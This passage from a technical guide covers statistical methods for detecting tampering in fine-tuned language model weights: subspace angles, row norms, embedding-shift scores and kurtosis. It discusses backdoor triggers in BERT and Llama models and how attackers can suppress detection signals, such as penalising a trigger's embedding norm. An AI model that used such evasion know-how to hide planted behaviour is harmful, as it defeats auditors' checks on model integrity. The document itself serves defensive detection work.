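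The formula with only the base's gap is an approximation for small deltas. Suppose training subtracts 0.06 from the entry 10 and adds 0.06 to the entry 9.9. The diagonal is now 9.94 and 9.96, so the two directions trade places and the top singular vector jumps by 90°. The formula allows at most 0.06/0.1 = 0.6, or 37°. The strict theorem uses the gap between a kept singular value of one matrix and a left-out singular value of the other, here 10 − 9.94 = 0.06, which gives a limit of 1 and permits the jump. By Weyl's inequality, this gap is at least the base's gap minus the delta's spectral norm, so a version that needs only the base's spectrum is

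‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖ΔW‖₂).

It says nothing once the delta's spectral norm reaches half the gap.

That is the usual situation in a large matrix. The base in the worked example has 1,000 singular values between 0 and 63, so neighbours are about 0.06 apart on average. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a delta with a spectral norm of 0.63, ten times that spacing, so Wedin's bound is uninformative for almost any k. The actual rotation is much smaller than this suggests, because the delta's effect on any one pair of directions is only about 0.01. In a first-order calculation, an individual singular vector tilts by around 10°, almost entirely towards its nearest neighbours in the ranking. The subspace of the top 100 vectors keeps an average squared cosine above 99.9%, since most of the mixing happens inside it.

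### Matching vectors by index or comparing subspaces

A common shortcut skips the subspace and compares the first singular vector of one matrix with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on. This works if the singular values are far apart. If they are close, vectors can mix or swap places, and the index-matched cosine falls although the matrix responds to the same set of directions. Adding a third direction to the example makes the effect of k visible. The base now has singular values 10, 9.9 and 5, and the delta is 0.05 in every off-diagonal entry:

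| k | Principal angles | Average squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 23° | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0° and 0.8° | 0.9999 |
| 3 | 0°, 0° and 0° | 1 |

Only the result at k = 2 is informative, because the cutoff falls in the wide gap between the singular values 9.9 and 5. At k = 1 the cutoff separates two directions with nearly equal singular values, and at k = 3 the angles cannot show any difference.

Two published findings seem to conflict on how much fine-tuning changes the dominant singular subspaces, but the studies made different comparisons. Si and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions and matched singular vectors by index. The top vectors of the base and the derivative were nearly orthogonal, while the remaining vectors stayed closely aligned. Ge and colleagues compared the subspaces that held 95% of each matrix's squared norm. Across eight fine-tunes, the subspaces of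 the query, key and value matrices hardly moved, with similarities from 99.55% to 99.96%.

The difference in method could account for the gap. In the swap from 10 and 9.9 to 9.94 and 9.96, the index-matched cosine is exactly 0 while the subspace similarity is 100%. But the studies also differ in model and task. Ge and colleagues measured ViT-Large, an image classifier, after training on sets of photographs. The rotation also depends on the size of the delta, which neither paper gives.

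Some evidence suggests that method does not fully explain the disagreement. Ge and colleagues repeated their comparison in three layers for many values of k and found similarities between 0.9 and 0.9999 throughout. If that range includes k = 1, the top vector alone turned by at most about 18°, so an index-matched comparison of these image models would not have found orthogonal vectors either. In LLaMA3-8B, the top vectors turned while the rest stayed put, which is the reverse of what a diffuse change produces. Singular values are usually furthest apart at the top of the spectrum and closer together lower down, so a diffuse delta should scramble the lower vectors first. The LLaMA3-8B delta must therefore act mainly among the top directions, which fits the other finding of Si and colleagues, that only the largest singular values grew. Computing both measures on one pair of models would settle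 how much of the disagreement is due to method.

The 99.5% figure is also less strict than it sounds. In Ge and colleagues' method, each matrix has a trainable core of k × k numbers, and the total of 10.5 million over 72 matrices implies that k is about 380 out of 1,024. Unrelated subspaces of that size would have a similarity of 37%. One completely new direction among 380 would lower the similarity by only 0.26 points, so subspaces that score 99.55% could still differ by one whole direction.

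A model's behaviour can also change while its singular subspaces stay nearly fixed. When Ge and colleagues fully fine-tuned a model on one of four image datasets and tested it on the other three, it lost 17.8% of its original accuracy on average. The subspace similarities for those four datasets are all above 99.5%.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues compared the top-k subspaces of language models before and after training. They followed Qwen3-8B through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and examined a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model after more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They also compared two derivatives of Qwen3-14B with matched mathematics scores, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the subspaces substantially more than reinforcement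 learning in each case. The rotation was also small in six models trained by reinforcement learning to act as agents and in two trained on human preferences.

Part of the difference must come from the size of the update. Reinforcement learning usually changes the weights less, and a smaller delta rotates the subspaces less, whatever its direction. In the Qwen3-14B pair, 68.3% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests a much smaller delta. Adding random noise with the same norm as the delta to the base weights would show how much of the rotation comes from size alone.

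Zhu and colleagues argue that direction matters too. They rebuilt each base matrix from its strongest singular directions and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than chance would predict. Rounding to bf16 explains some of this, because principal weights tend to be large. Their training experiment is better evidence. They ran reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different halves of the weights frozen:

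| Weights free to change | Average score on four mathematics tests, 320 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal half only | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Other half only | 55.4 | 56.9 |

Training the principal half gave the lowest score at both points, though the difference between the halves is only about 1.5 points.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* tries to make supervised fine-tuning behave more like reinforcement learning in this respect. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

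λ ‖U₀ᵀ(W − W₀)V₀‖_F²,

where U₀ and V₀ hold the top 768 left and right singular vectors of the base matrix W₀. The motive is that these directions matter most to the model's existing abilities. In an early attention matrix of three models, the block that the top 768 directions define covers about 5% of the matrix but captures about 20% of the squared gradient. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, all trained on mathematics, the penalty reduced the rotation in most layers.

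The penalty restrains only the part of the delta that maps the top 768 input directions to the top 768 output directions. Changes in that block mix the protected vectors among themselves and leave the subspace they span in place. The part of the delta that connects protected directions with unprotected ones tilts the subspace, and the penalty doesn't restrain it. The measured rotation is still smaller because the measurement uses at most 512 vectors, and the penalty restrains their mixing with the next vectors in the ranking, 513 to 768, which are also in the protected block.

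Less rotation went with somewhat less forgetting. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 47.3 on six tests outside mathematics before training, 41.1 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 42.8 after fine-tuning with the penalty. A rival method that weights training tokens by their probability scored higher, at 43.8, even though it moved the model's internal representations furthest from the base. It also learned less mathematics. Rotation is therefore at best a rough guide to how much fine-tuning has damaged a model's other abilities.

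### Left and right vectors turn together

He and Cao compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its instruction-tuned version and with a reasoning model trained from the same base on long worked solutions. For each weight matrix, they computed the rotations of the left and right singular vectors, Q₁ = U_baseᵀU_post and Q₂ = V_baseᵀV_post. The two rotations were nearly equal. In the attention output matrix of the first layer, the absolute values of Q₁ and Q₂ are almost identical over the first 25 dimensions, and most of the diagonal of Q₁ᵀQ₂ is close to 1. He and Cao interpret this shared rotation as the part of training that encodes what the model learned about meaning.

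Ordinary perturbation theory predicts the same pattern for almost any small change. Take a two-by-two base with σ₁ and σ₂ on its diagonal and add b and c to the off-diagonal entries, b in the top row. The left vectors turn by θ_L and the right vectors by θ_R, where

tan(θ_R + θ_L) = (b + c)/(σ₁ − σ₂) and tan(θ_R − θ_L) = (b − c)/(σ₁ + σ₂).

The rotation shared by the left and right singular vectors depends on the gap between the singular values, while the difference between the two rotations depends on the sum of the singular values, which is far larger than the gap when the values are close. With singular values of 10 and 9.9 and a delta whose off-diagonal entries are b = 0.05 and c = 0, the left vectors turn by 13.2° and the right vectors by 13.4°, even though the delta is not symmetric. In a large matrix, most of the rotation happens between neighbours with nearly equal singular values,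 so random noise should also turn the left and right vectors together. Adding noise with the same norm as the delta to the base would test whether the shared rotation is informative about training.

The metric He and Cao use also needs a baseline. It divides the Frobenius norm of Q₁ᵀQ₂ − I by n, the number of rows in the square matrix. For n = 1,536 it can never exceed 0.051, and two unrelated rotations give about 0.036. A value of 0.01 would therefore be a meaningful but imperfect match, though it looks like almost perfect agreement. They also plot the distance between Q₁ and the identity, which shows whether the vectors moved at all.

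### Intruder dimensions

Rotation describes base directions that have moved, but training can also add new ones. In 2024, Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues gave the name "intruder dimensions" to singular vectors that rank near the top in the derivative but resemble none of the base's. As Ge and colleagues summarise that work, LoRA introduces these dimensions, which degrade the model's performance on tasks it had already learned.

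The threshold from the section on norms shows why a low-rank update is more likely to produce a new singular direction. The base matrix in the worked example has a largest singular value of 63. Adding a single direction of strength 50, which is 5% of the base's Frobenius norm, raises the top singular value to 70, and the corresponding singular vector has a squared cosine of 0.60 with the added direction. A diffuse change of the same Frobenius norm has a spectral norm of only about 3 and creates no new direction. LoRA puts its whole update into at most r directions, so it crosses the threshold at a much smaller total norm.

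An intruder at the top of the ranking moves every base direction down one place. Comparing vectors by index then pairs each one with the wrong partner and gives cosines near zero throughout, although only one direction is new. It is better to compare each top vector of the derivative with all the base's vectors and flag any whose best match is poor. The largest principal angle also detects an intruder, as long as k is small enough that the subspaces are not forced to overlap.

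### Angles that survive reordering

Principal angles can also help determine whether one model descends from another, because reordering an MLP's hidden units doesn't change the input subspace of its first matrix or the output subspace of its last one. The rotation that Zhu and colleagues applied to attention heads likewise preserves the input subspace of the value matrix and the output subspace of the output matrix.

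An inspector can therefore compare these subspaces without realigning the files. The angles are small for a real derivative with a modest delta. The average squared cosine should be near k/n for unrelated models. The test fails if someone has also reordered the residual stream's dimensions, because that permutes the remaining sides too.

### Planted changes and the angles between two deltas

Comparing the subspaces of W and W′ is a poor way to find a small planted change. In the worked example, the planted matrix has norm 1 and couples any given pair of the base's singular directions with a strength of about 0.001, whether it is a single row, ten entries or a dense rank-one matrix. Fine-tuning noise couples them about ten times as strongly, at 0.01. The planted change is also far too weak to appear as an intruder among base singular values of up to 63.

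The comparison becomes sensitive when the inspector applies it to the deltas. In the two tampered fine-tunes from the previous section, the planted change is a single direction of strength 1. The top singular vector of each delta has a squared cosine of 0.90 with that direction, so the two top vectors are about 26° apart, compared with roughly 89° for two independent deltas. The flattened cosine of the two tampered deltas is only 0.0099.

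Principal angles also compare the input and output sides separately. Two backdoors that respond to the same trigger but produce different behaviour might share the input direction v and have unrelated output directions u₁ and u₂. The inner product of u₁vᵀ and u₂vᵀ is then close to zero, so the flattened cosine does not reveal the shared input direction, but the angle between the right singular vectors is still 26°.

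The choice of k decides how visible this is. The table gives the expected values for two 1,000 × 1,000 deltas, treating everything except the shared direction as independent Gaussian noise:

| k | Average squared cosine, nothing shared | One shared direction | Smallest angle, nothing shared | One shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 81% | about 89° | 26° |
| 16 | 1.6% | 6.5% | about 75° | about 26° |
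| 100 | 10% | 10.6% | about 53° | 26° or less |
| 500 | 50% | 50.0% | near 0° | near 0° |

The average principal angle quickly stops revealing a shared direction as the subspace dimension k grows, and it is useless by k = 100. The smallest angle reveals it at much larger k, but it also fails once k reaches half the size of the matrix.

A small k can miss a planted direction. The table assumes that this direction is the strongest in each delta, but in the ordinary releases that Altaf measured, dozens of directions or more stand above the noise in each matrix. A planted direction could easily rank 30th, and a comparison of the top 16 would leave it out. Raising k to include it also brings in directions that ordinary training produced, and clean fine-tunes of the same base share some of these. The chance values in the table are therefore too low for real models, and the baseline for two deltas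 should come from pairs of clean fine-tunes of the same base, measured at the same k and in the same type of matrix. Computing the angles at several values of k also helps, because a shared direction makes the smallest angle drop suddenly at the k where it enters both subspaces, whereas general similarity between fine-tunes lowers the angle gradually.

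## Statistics for individual rows and columns

A singular direction usually mixes many rows and columns, so an outlier does not identify a particular part of the model. Statistics for individual rows and columns detect only changes aligned with the matrix's axes, but each row or column corresponds to something specific. In an embedding table, for example, an altered row shows which token's embedding changed.

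### What a row or column stands for

The meaning of a row or a column depends on what the matrix connects:

| Matrix | One row | One column |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table, output head | a token | a residual-stream coordinate |
| Query, key and value | a coordinate inside an attention head | a residual-stream coordinate |
| Attention output | a residual-stream coordinate | a coordinate inside an attention head |
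| First MLP matrix (W_fc) and gate | a hidden unit | a residual-stream coordinate |
| Last MLP matrix (W_proj) | a residual-stream coordinate | a hidden unit |

In every matrix, either the rows or the columns correspond to coordinates of the residual stream. These coordinates keep the same numbering in all layers, so an inspector can sum the squared changes for one coordinate over the whole model. This would expose a change that is small in each layer but always affects the same coordinate.

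*Locate-then-Merge* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) defines a neuron as a hidden unit's rows in W_fc and the gate matrix, together with its column in W_proj. In attention, it defines neuron k as row k of the query, key and value matrices and column k of the output matrix.

Single rows are less informative in attention than in an MLP. Each head occupies a block of consecutive rows, 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Rotating a head's value rows and undoing the rotation in the output matrix leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a change to one direction inside a head may spread over all of its rows. The norm of the whole block is a safer measure for heads because rotation does not affect it.

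### The measures

Write Δᵢ for row i of the delta, and Wᵢ and W′ᵢ for the same row in the base and the derivative. The delta norm of the row is

dᵢ = ‖Δᵢ‖ = √(sum of the row's squared changes).

The squared row norms of the delta sum to its squared Frobenius norm, and so do the squared column norms. One pass over the delta is enough to compute both sets of norms.

The cosine between the old and the new row is

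cᵢ = ⟨Wᵢ, W′ᵢ⟩ / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖W′ᵢ‖).

The row cosine cᵢ ignores any change in the row's length, which is sometimes an advantage. In a gated MLP, multiplying a row of W_fc by 1.03 and dividing the matching column of W_proj by 1.03 does not affect the output. In the worked example, this would give the row a delta norm of about 0.95, three times the ordinary value, but the cosine would not change. Values of cᵢ are so close to 1 that 1 − cᵢ is easier to read. As with whole matrices, the sums need 64-bit arithmetic.

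Both measures give one number per row, and the inspector then needs to know which rows are unusual. The simplest summary is the ratio of the largest dᵢ to the median. A z-score also accounts for how much ordinary rows vary:

zᵢ = (dᵢ − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median of |dᵢ − median|. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the row norms are Gaussian.

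This robust z-score uses medians because an extreme row inflates the mean and standard deviation, which lowers its own ordinary z-score. Among m rows, an ordinary z-score can never exceed (m − 1)/√m, however large the outlier. This limit is 31.6 for 1,000 rows but only 3.2 for 12 attention heads, so an ordinary z-score with a threshold of 4 would never flag a head.

### The three planted changes

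Suppose a row has n entries and its delta is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. Its norm is then close to s√n, and the norm's own standard deviation is s/√2 whatever the length of the row. In the worked example, ordinary rows have norms of 0.316 ± 0.007. The planted changes, each with a norm of 1, affect the rows as follows:

| Planted change | Rows affected | Norm of an affected row | Ratio to median | Robust z | Ordinary z |
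|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 1 | 1.05 | 3.3 | 104 | 30 |
| Ten entries | 10 | 0.45 | 1.4 | 18 | 9 |
| Dense rank-one matrix | 1,000 | 0.318 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The single changed row is easy to identify because its 1 − cᵢ is 0.00055, eleven times that of an ordinary row. The ten-entry change, which the spectral norm missed, raises the values for ten rows and ten columns well above the rest. Those rows and columns intersect in 100 of the matrix's million cells, including the ten edited ones.

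The dense rank-one matrix goes undetected because it adds a norm of only 0.0316 to each row, which raises the row's norm by a fifth of a standard deviation. Every row's norm rises equally, so the median rises too. The same is true of the columns.

An inspector needs both row and column norms. The one-row change adds 0.0316 to every column, so it doesn't stand out in the column norms, just as the rank-one matrix doesn't stand out in the row norms.

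The same arithmetic shows that block norms can reveal changes that are hard to see in row norms. If the planted change acts on one direction of a 64-row head instead of on one row, and spreads evenly over the head's rows, each row has a norm of 0.340 and a z-score of 3.4, which hardly stands out among 1,000 rows. The norm of the whole block rises from 2.53 to 2.72. Block norms also have a standard deviation of only 0.007, so this is a rise of 27 standard deviations.

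### Testing thousands of rows

If the norms are Gaussian, a single row has about a 0.13% chance of a z-score above 3, so an untouched matrix with 1,000 rows will have 1.35 such rows on average. Llama-3.1-8B has about two million tokens, hidden units and head coordinates across its matrices, and roughly 2,700 of these would exceed 3 by chance.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction. To keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, the inspector divides 5% by the number of rows and flags only rows with a p-value below that threshold. For 1,000 rows the threshold is 0.005%, which corresponds to a z-score of 3.9. The correction holds even if the rows depend on one another.

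| Rows tested | False alarms expected at z > 3 | Corrected threshold | Planted norm that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one matrix of the example) | 1.35 | 3.9 | 0.135 |
| 49,152 (a small model's vocabulary) | 66 | 4.8 | 0.150 |
| 2,000,000 (an 8-billion-parameter model) | 2,700 | 5.5 | 0.161 |

The last column gives the norm that a change planted in one row of the example needs for that row's expected norm to reach the threshold. Searching two thousand times as many rows raises this norm by less than a fifth, so the correction reduces the test's sensitivity only slightly. The row test is also more sensitive than the spectral norm to this kind of change, because the spectral norm can distinguish a planted direction from noise only at a strength of 0.316.

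The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict alternative that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged rows, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It suits an inspector who can check a few dozen flagged rows by other methods.

Both corrections still rely on the Gaussian assumption. They protect against chance fluctuations among rows that training affected similarly. If clean training changes some rows far more than others, the z-scores of those rows will exceed every threshold in the table. The largest z-score found in clean fine-tunes of the same base is a better threshold because it reflects both the uneven changes and the number of rows searched.

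### Embedding rows that expose a trigger

A row test has the most direct meaning on the embedding table, and backdoor researchers used it there early. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT, a 2018 language model that developers commonly fine-tuned into classifiers. In its experiments, attackers poisoned the training data for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, so that a rare trigger word forced the answer. The defender had the original BERT and a small set of clean examples.

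The norm of a word's embedding shift is not enough by itself, because common words move further than rare ones during ordinary training. A word's row receives updates mainly when the word appears in the training text. Zhang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the norm of the shift grows roughly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. They therefore score each word by

‖δᵢ‖ / log max(fᵢ, 20),

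where δᵢ is the shift of the word's row and fᵢ is how often the word occurs in a large body of normal text. The floor of 20 stops very rare words from getting high scores merely because the denominator is tiny.

A trigger word breaks the pattern because an attacker picks a word that is rare in normal text, so that it does not turn up by accident, and puts it in many poisoned examples. Its row moves as far as a common word's row would, but the change is divided by a rare word's denominator. On the film-review data, the trigger scored 0.4353 and the other words scored below 0.1.

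Zhang and colleagues used the score to clean models rather than to detect tampering. Their method resets the 200 highest-scoring rows to their original values in every model, even clean ones. With one trigger word, at least 199 of the 200 would be false alarms if an inspector treated every listed row as tampered with. The gap between 0.4353 and 0.1 suggests that a threshold could do better, but it comes from one example.

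The defenders combined resetting the rows with pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and then trained briefly on clean data, but this did not always remove the backdoor. Over seven attacks, the average success rate fell from 100% to 62%. It fell sharply for the three attacks that manipulated the trigger's embedding directly, but stayed at 100% for the four that worked only through poisoned training data. An outlying row can thus identify the trigger even when the behaviour depends on other weights.

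An attacker can also suppress the signal. Zhang and colleagues trained one backdoor with a heavy penalty on the size of the trigger word's embedding to defeat their own method. The trigger still worked every time, and accuracy on clean reviews was 91.3%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary trigger-word attack.

The frequency correction should also cause false alarms in chat models. The special tokens that mark the start and end of a message hardly occur in ordinary text but occur in every training conversation. Trigger words have the same pattern, so the rows for these special tokens should score very high even after benign instruction training. An inspector should list these tokens separately and compare their shifts with those in other chat models from the same base.

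A trigger's row is also harder to pick out when the model uses its embedding table as the output head. Every row then takes part in predicting every next token, so all rows change at every training step, whereas a row in a separate embedding table is updated only by text containing its token. BERT's classifiers avoid this problem because they do not predict words.

### When the embedding table does not change

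This test cannot detect anything in many current fine-tunes, because LoRA training usually leaves the embedding table unchanged and some full fine-tunes freeze it too. Khilar, who froze the table in the backdoored models described earlier, points out that the signal used in *Fine-mixing* is then exactly zero. Finding the trigger in these models requires looking at the matrices that take the token's vector as input and converting their deltas into token scores.

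The reverse case, in which only the trigger's rows change, is the easiest to detect. The backdoor of this kind mentioned in the first section was in Llama-3-8B and, according to Khilar, had success rates between 93.5% and 98.3%. The delta of such a model has only a few nonzero rows. The median and the MAD are therefore both zero, so the ratio and the robust z-score divide by zero, and a program that replaces such results with 0 would report that nothing is wrong. Before computing either measure, the inspector should count the rows that changed and, if there are only a few, list them.

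### Rows after a rank-one factual edit

Row norms miss a dense rank-one change, but such a change also makes the rows point in more similar directions. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tested this on the factual edits that Meng and colleagues introduced. They write the last MLP matrix with one row per hidden unit, so their rows are the columns of W_proj.

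Let wᵢ be the weights of hidden unit i in the base. A rank-one edit changes them to

w′ᵢ = wᵢ + aᵢb,

where b is the same vector for every unit and aᵢ is a single number. Every unit therefore moves along the same line. Units with positive aᵢ move towards b, and units with negative aᵢ move away from it. If most of the aᵢ have the same sign, most units move the same way and the angles between them shrink.

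The measure is the average cosine over all pairs of different rows. For unrelated rows of similar length it starts near zero. Suppose the aᵢ are all the same size, a share p of them have the same sign, and the edit has a relative Frobenius norm of ε. For a small edit, the average cosine then rises to about

(2p − 1)² ε².

If all the signs agree, this is ε². With 80% agreement it is 0.36ε², and with an even split the positive and negative contributions cancel, leaving about zero. Unequal aᵢ change these values, but for rows of similar length the average cannot rise by much more than ε².

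Youssef and colleagues found that more than 80% of the aᵢ share a sign in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older open models, but only about half do in Llama-3-8B. The activation function may explain this. The aᵢ derive from the hidden units' activations on the edited subject. In the GPT models these tend to be slightly negative, whereas Llama's gate multiplies each one by a number of either sign. The test works on the models that the formula predicts. The table gives the average cosine before editing, and the lowest and highest averages over 31 types of fact, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters:

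| Model | Before editing | After one edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.00009 | 0.0055 to 0.0179 |
| GPT-J | 0.00019 | 0.0016 to 0.0053 |
| Llama-3-8B | about 0 | −0.0000005 to −0.0000003 |

In GPT2-XL the average rises by a factor of 60 to 200, and Youssef and colleagues conclude that edited layers in the GPT models are easy to tell from unedited ones. But each figure is an average over about 100 edits, and individual edits vary widely. For two types of fact in GPT2-XL, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean. The three highest averages for GPT-J have standard deviations about four to five times the mean, so a few extreme edits produce them. The table does not include the share of edited matrices that a threshold would catch.

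The paper's headline figures of 99% and 94% measure different things. The first is for a task in which part of the model is trained on 600 edited matrices to output the answer that an edit inserted, which it does with up to 99% accuracy. This task requires already knowing which matrix was edited. The second figure is the share of edits that could be undone by removing the strongest singular directions from the edited matrix. In GPT2-XL, removing one direction restored the original answer in 87% of cases, and removing eleven did so in 94.5%. In Llama-3-8B, removing one direction worked in only 5% of cases, and removing fifteen worked in 80%.

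Reversal gives indirect evidence of how visible an edit is without the base model. In GPT2-XL, the strongest direction of the edited matrix is almost exactly the edit (cosine 0.98). In Llama-3-8B, the edit is spread over several of the matrix's top directions, none of which matches it closely. Edits made with newer methods are even less visible. For AlphaEdit, which keeps its changes away from directions that hold other knowledge, the best reversal came after removing 475 directions in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama-3-8B.

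The row-similarity test works only when the edits are large. By the bound above, the edits in GPT2-XL must have changed the matrix by at least roughly 7% to 13% of its norm. In the worked example, the dense rank-one change is 0.1% of the base's norm and could raise the average cosine by at most 0.000001, well below the fluctuation of about 0.00004 in the average for a random matrix of that size.

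If the base model is available, subtracting it is far more sensitive. If the edit is the only difference between the two models, all rows of the delta are parallel, whatever the signs of the aᵢ, and the delta has a stable rank of 1 apart from rounding. If fine-tuning noise hides the edit, as in the example, the average cosine between the delta's rows is still about 0.01 when all the signs agree, more than 200 times the random fluctuation. It is again zero when the signs are evenly split. Squaring the cosines before averaging removes the dependence on sign, but the result is essentially the participation ratio from the section on norms, and ordinary training moves that ratio far from its value for noise.

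### A few neurons change far more than the rest

All these tests assume that an honest fine-tune treats most rows alike, which it often does not. Yu and Ananiadou compared Llama 3 with a version that other developers had trained to answer questions about images. For each neuron they added up the absolute changes of its weights,

Cᵢ = sum over j of |ΔWᵢⱼ|.

They plot two matrices, the first MLP matrix of layer 31 and the query matrix of layer 1. In both, a few neurons, none of them deliberately planted, changed much more than most. They report similar patterns in other layers and matrices. The plots have no z-scores, but judging by eye, these neurons would stand out in any ranking.

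The most altered rows seem to hold much of what the model learned. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, the model scored 0% when its language weights were reset to Llama 3's. Keeping only the largest individual changes raised the score to 7%. When Yu and Ananiadou also rescaled the remaining changes in the most altered neurons to restore each neuron's original total change, the score rose to 52.6%. A few strongly altered rows are therefore a normal result of teaching a model a new skill.

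A row's sum of absolute changes is also a weaker detector than its norm for some edits. In the worked example, an ordinary row has a sum of 7.98 ± 0.19. The changed row's sum is 31.6, so it is as obvious as before. But the sum for each row with one of the ten edited entries is only 8.29, which is 1.6 standard deviations above the ordinary value and far below any corrected threshold. The norm squares the changes, which gives a single large entry much more weight.

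### Neurons that matter but hardly move

Ranking neurons by how much their weights changed can also show whether a given set of neurons came from the base model or from later training. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran six models on factual questions and picked out the MLP neurons whose activity best predicted a false answer, which were fewer than 0.1% of all neurons. They then measured how far instruction training had moved each neuron's weights.

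To score a neuron's drift, they compute 1 minus the cosine between its old and new weights, once for its row in W_fc and once for its column in W_proj. They convert each value to an ordinary z-score within its own matrix, so that a matrix that changed a lot overall does not dominate, and average the two. They then rank all neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed). A set of neurons unrelated to drift would have an average rank of 0.5.

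The neurons linked to false answers mostly changed less than average. Their mean rank was about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, a much weaker but still statistically significant tendency. Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons formed in pretraining and that instruction training left them largely unchanged. This agrees with their finding that the same neurons also predict false answers in the base models.

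A small change in a row does not show that its neuron is unimportant, because a neuron inherited from the base model can strongly affect behaviour without appearing near the top of any drift ranking. The drift score also leaves out the gate matrix and ignores changes in the length of a neuron's weight vectors.

### Bands that separate training runs share

Reinforcement learning produces more regular unevenness. Zhu and colleagues found the bands described earlier in five models trained from one 1.5-billion-parameter base. They measured agreement between runs with the Jaccard overlap, the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. For the seven matrices of one layer, the average overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60. It would have been between 0.37 and 0.47 if each run had changed the same number of weights at random positions.

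Computing the share of changed entries in each row and column locates the bands. In the query matrix, the row shares rise and fall sharply, both between heads and within them, while the column shares show no clear pattern. In the attention output matrix, the column shares vary this way and the row shares show no clear pattern. The bands thus follow the head side of each matrix, not the residual-stream side. They appear early and persist. In one run, the peaks after 240 steps were still in the same places after 720 and 1,200 steps, although many more weights had changed by then. Models from the Llama and Mistral families show similar bands.

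The base model seems to determine where the bands fall. Zhu and colleagues applied the head rotation described earlier to two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model, also reordered the heads in one of them, and trained the model again. The overlap with an earlier run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. Rounding probably contributes to the shared pattern, because rotation also changes which weights are small enough to show a change.

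A row can also have a high share of changed entries but a tiny delta norm, for example when 60% of its entries moved by the smallest possible step. The inspector should compute both statistics for derivatives trained by reinforcement learning.

Because derivatives of the same base can share bands of raised rows, a raised row in a suspect's query matrix is weak evidence of tampering if the same row is raised in other derivatives, and stronger evidence if it is raised only in the suspect. The bands that Zhu and colleagues mapped in five cleanly trained models are contiguous, so a head with a single raised row does not fit that pattern.

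## Kurtosis of the delta's entries

Kurtosis summarises all the entries of a delta in one number, regardless of their row or column. It is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest, so it responds to a kind of edit that barely changes the spectral norm. Computing it takes two passes over the delta and no SVD. Researchers have also computed the kurtosis of the weights themselves to work out which of two related models came first.

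### Definition and sampling error

For N entries x₁, x₂, … with mean x̄,

kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ ÷ (mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²)².

Gaussian entries have a kurtosis of 3, whatever their standard deviation. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. Software differs on which it returns (the Python library SciPy returns excess kurtosis by default), and papers don't always specify which they report.

The fourth power makes kurtosis sensitive to extreme entries. An entry ten times the usual size adds 100 times as much as an ordinary entry to the sum of squares, but 10,000 times as much to the sum of fourth powers. Kurtosis ranges from 1, when all entries have the same magnitude and half are negative, to about N, the number of entries, when only one entry is nonzero.

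For N independent Gaussian entries, the measured kurtosis varies around 3 with a standard error of √(24/N). If the entries have standard deviation 1, small errors in the averages of x⁴ and x² shift the kurtosis by the average of x⁴ − 6x², minus its expected value. The variance of x⁴ − 6x² is 96 + 72 − 144 = 24, so the variance of the average is 24/N. With the million entries of the worked example, the standard error is 0.005.

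### The three planted changes

| Delta | Kurtosis | Standard errors from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 3.00 ± 0.005 | – |
| Noise + one row | 3.10 | 20 |
| Noise + dense rank-one matrix | 3.00 | 0 |
| Noise + ten entries | 12.8 | 2,000 |

Each of the ten edited entries is 31.6 times the noise's standard deviation, so in units of that standard deviation each adds about a million to the sum of fourth powers. The million ordinary entries together add about three million. The edited entries therefore account for 77% of the sum but only 1% of the squared norm.

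In this example, a planted change of norm 1 spread equally over n entries adds about 100/n to the kurtosis. If n is more than about 6,700, the kurtosis is within three standard errors of its value for pure noise. The dense rank-one matrix changes all million entries, so its effect on the kurtosis is undetectable.

Kurtosis doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every entry of the delta leaves it unchanged. Unlike with the Frobenius norm, an inspector can interpret it without knowing how hard the publisher trained the model. Kurtosis also doesn't depend on position. Ten large entries give the same value whether they are scattered over the matrix or side by side in one row, so an inspector can't use it to locate them.

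Computing the kurtosis of each row separately shows which rows contain the edits. An ordinary row of 1,000 entries has a kurtosis of 3 ± 0.15, and a row with one of the ten edited entries has a kurtosis of about 250. If the shifts in the wholly altered row are equal in size and mixed in sign, its kurtosis is only about 1.35, so a search for high values alone would miss it.

### Innocent causes of a high value

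Ordinary training and storage can raise the kurtosis well above 3 without any tampering.

One cause is exact zeros, which are common when a checkpoint is stored in bf16. Suppose a share p of the entries is exactly zero, at random positions, and the rest are Gaussian. Both averages in the definition shrink by the factor 1 − p, but the second is squared, so

kurtosis = 3/(1 − p).

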